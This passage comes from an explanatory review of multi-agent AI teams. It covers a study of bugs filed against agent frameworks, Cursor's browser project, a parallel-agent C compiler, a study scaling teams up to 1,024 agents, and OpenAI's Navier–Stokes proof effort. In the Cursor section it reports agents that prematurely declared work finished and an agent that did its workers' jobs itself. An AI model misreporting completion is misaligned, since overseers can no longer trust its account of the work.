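| Feature requests | 13.2% | A user wants to see which tools each agent used |
| Implementation | 10.6% | Steps meant to run in parallel run one after another |
| Tools | 9.2% | A manager agent sends structured data to a tool that accepts only text |
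| Integration | 6.7% | A group of agents stops calling functions when it runs over a web connection |
| Eleven smaller kinds | 23.6% | Every agent does its job twice |

The most common problem in the largest group was failed coordination or handoff, with 62 issues. But the filtering may have removed many relevant issues. In a trial on 500 random issues, two people judged that 102 (20%) concerned agent teams, while the final 944 issues are only 4% of the whole collection.

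The researchers identified a cause for 540 issues. Workflow problems, such as steps in the wrong order or information lost between agents, made up 29.4% of the causes. Faulty connections to tools made up 11.7% and memory problems 11.1%. The researchers found a solution for 427 issues, most often a change to the workflow (26.0%), the configuration (15.0%) or the connections to tools (11.9%).

A handoff in PraisonAI, one of the 21 projects, failed because of the order in which the software did two things:

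1. A user sent a request to the first agent.
2. The first agent's language model read the request and called a tool that hands the conversation to a second agent.
3. The second agent received the chat history, which did not yet contain the request.
4. The software added the request to the history, too late for the second agent to read it.

The second agent therefore never received the request and had no task. A better language model would not have prevented this. The software needed to store the message before starting the handoff. Someone who saw only the agent's output might wrongly conclude that it had ignored the request or forgotten the conversation, and MAST has labels for both.

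Another PraisonAI user reported that agents kept using the web address example.com instead of the one specified. The software had failed to pass the address from the agents' memory to their tools, which fell back on a built-in default. In a different project, agents misread one another's messages because the software had labelled agents' replies as user input. Both problems were programming bugs, though they looked like disobedience or poor reasoning by the agents. These cases fit Chen and colleagues' finding that failures are easier to attribute when the record includes each agent's inputs.

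Software can also take over a decision that models make unreliably, such as when to end a conversation. One solution in AutoGen was to end the conversation by calling a function instead of waiting for a model to write an agreed closing word.

None of the study's 14 categories of cause is an error by the language model, but such errors may still be common. A user whose agent reasons badly has little reason to report it to the developers of the surrounding software, who cannot fix the model. Silent errors are also mostly missing, because somebody has to notice a fault before reporting it. Only 20 of the 944 issues were classified as wrong results from runs that otherwise finished normally. The shop's report of €2,470.00 would have entered a tracker only if the shopkeeper had spotted the mistake and suspected the software that connects the agents. Intermittent faults are hard to explain even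 when users report them, and developers had trouble reproducing 27 of the 128 issues that the researchers counted as unsolved.

### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported that hundreds of Cursor's agents had written over a million lines of code for a new web browser in about a week. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes earlier arrangements that failed.

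Lin began with a single agent, which wrote a plan to follow but lost track and repeatedly reported success far too early. Cursor later tried a team of equals that claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock that let only one agent edit the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents completed only as much work as one to three would have. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and left the hard parts of the browser to others.

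Cursor then gave agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor assigned it to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. No round could end until its slowest worker finished. Cursor removed the rounds by combining the planner and executor in one agent, but this agent had to plan, assign, review and merge all the work. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too soon.

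In the final design, a main planner divides the project into areas and gives some of them to other planners, which can divide them further. Each worker receives one task and a separate copy of the code, and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner a report that includes any doubts and any departures from the task. Cursor had earlier assigned one agent to check and merge all the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve their own conflicts. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that most changes merged without a conflict because the system divided the tasks well.

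The system submitted up to about 1,000 changes an hour, partly because Cursor stopped requiring each change to be free of errors. Earlier, when it did, a single typo could halt the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote one another's repairs. Lin reports that without the requirement, the number of errors stayed small and roughly constant, and suggests having an agent repair a copy of the code before each release.

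Some faults came from the instructions people wrote. Agents told to implement the web's technical standards spent their time on obscure features. Lin also blames the original specification for the structure of the browser's first version, which could not be extended into a complete browser.

The accounts give little information about how well the browser works. Lin writes that the code was almost entirely runnable and that Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser, but gives no test results. The accounts also report only that the project used "trillions of tokens", without giving a price.

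### A C compiler tested against another compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no orchestrator and could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after the task to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project, then merged in the others' changes and resolved any conflicts.

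Claims worked much better in Carlini's project than in Cursor's team of equals, probably because Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, so a forgotten lock blocked only that task. Cursor's agents all needed the same file to choose or update a task, so one forgotten lock could hold up the whole team. The two projects also used different language models, which may explain part of the difference.

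The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Until then, each agent could choose a different failing test or a different small program to compile. The kernel was one huge job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files that the agents' compiler had built, and the agent could narrow those down further. This let different agents find different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed a further search to find them.

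A better test, the comparison with GCC, split one failure into many smaller ones that agents could investigate separately, so nobody had to rewrite the kernel or plan its parts.

Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared code. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines, passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build Linux for three kinds of processor. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Carlini could not fix all of these limitations because new features and repairs kept breaking existing functions.

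Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created several widely used compiler tools, examined this project's code and called it a "competent textbook implementation".

### From one agent to 1,024

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of adding agents to a team. Their system, from Microsoft Research, has no orchestrator. Agents post their current tasks, findings and failed approaches on a shared board. They settle overlapping claims to tasks through direct messages and merge their own work.

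The agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program without internet access. They could run the original but not read its code, and hidden tests compared the two programs' behaviour. The researchers chose the five hardest of the benchmark's 200 tasks and used GPT-5.6 Sol throughout. They tried the largest team only on Pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, Pandoc |
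|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | – |
| 32 | 26.52% | – |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.06% |

The single agent had the same six hours, and whenever it stopped early, the software prompted it to try the original program on new inputs. Lyu, Yin and Zhang found that a similar instruction greatly improved a single agent's result, so this baseline is stronger than an agent allowed to stop early.

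The teams had far more computation, though. Agents started at intervals, and if all of them worked until the end, the team of 128 had nearly 120 times as much working time as the single agent. The team of 1,024 had about seven times as much as the team of 128 and scored four percentage points higher on Pandoc. Eight agents scored barely higher than one. Zhan and colleagues don't report token counts or cost, so a user can't tell whether several separate attempts by single agents would have been better value. They also give no margin of error.

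The extra agents saved time. On Pandoc, the team of 128 had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while the single agent had not reached 30% after two hours.

The paper does not report what failed first, but parts of the design address failures seen in other teams. The researchers started the agents one at a time so that fewer would claim the same work. Forty-five minutes before the deadline, they told all the agents to stop adding features and merge what was ready. (The agent that tried to rebuild seqtk ran out of time before it could combine its workers' code.) In the Pandoc project, the agent that wrote a change would update and test it, then ask another agent to merge it. After this failed several times, the agents agreed that one agent should do all three steps together, which leaves less time for the main version to change in between.

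### OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that a fluid obeying them can start out moving smoothly and still reach unlimited speed in finite time, which settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) only outlines how the agents were organised. OpenAI divided them into groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Agents could communicate only within their own group. Later, OpenAI used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI does not explain how these agents divided the work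 or whether anything went wrong between them.

People also steered the project. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

The agents found the proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language whose proof checker confirmed every step. This check is more complete than any test available to a team building a browser, and it also covers how the parts of a proof fit together. If one agent proves a result only for a special case and another uses it for all cases, the proof fails.

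The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents may also have practiced working together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes interviews in which the researcher Noam Brown explained that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents. It gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals jointly.

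### Why large teams succeeded where pairs failed

These successes are compatible with the poor results of pairs in CooperBench and ParallACT, because the large teams worked under easier conditions in several respects. Their agents shared one goal, whereas in most of the pair experiments each agent was given only its own requirement. The agents on Carlini's compiler could merge the latest code, see what had broken and try again, while most pairs could not repair a failed merge. The compiler agents could also move to another task when two of them chose the same one, which the pairs could not do.

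The standard of success also differed. Pairs had to meet both requirements in full, but the compiler counts as a success for passing 99% of tests on most suites, and Cursor accepted a steady rate of errors. In the five rebuilding tasks, even the team of 128 agents failed more than 70% of the tests on average.

Engineers also changed the arrangement of agents when it failed, as Cursor did several times. CooperBench and ParallACT measure how well a fixed arrangement works, while the project accounts describe arrangements that people had adapted to one job.

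A less successful project from Anthropic suggests how much these conditions matter. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents. Each team had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. The games ran at an unplayable speed and had incomprehensible controls. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference. A team of 80 agents running on Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler, proposed 980 changes and merged few of them.

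The compiler team had 16 agents, two weeks and thousands of tests with known answers, whereas no test suite can establish that a game is enjoyable. Several conditions differed between the projects, so it is unclear from the comparison which mattered most. Agents running newer models merged most of their changes, but with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview this was mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a large share of their changes while also working extensively on shared files.

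### Who publishes, and compared with what

Anthropic, Cursor, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell AI products, so they have a commercial reason to publicise successes. Even if every published account is accurate, together they can make success look more common than it is. Suppose 100 companies try to build something large with a team of agents and 10 succeed. If eight of the successful companies and two of the others publish accounts, readers will see a success rate of 80% instead of 10%. Django's merged changes had a similar bias, since developers had already reviewed them.

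Companies' reports of their own failures are more believable than their general claims of success, because companies have little reason to invent failures. Cursor's trouble with a shared lock and the 16 compiler agents stuck on one bug are good evidence that these problems occur. The accounts are weaker evidence about remedies, because the engineers usually changed several things over time and did not test each change separately.

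Most of the accounts also lack a fair single-agent baseline. Cursor's first agent failed at the browser task, but it used an earlier model and a much simpler set-up than the final team. Carlini and OpenAI do not report testing a single agent with the same budget. Zhan and colleagues gave their single agent equal time but far less computation.

Anthropic compared a team of agents with agents working independently in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient in the code that both searched.
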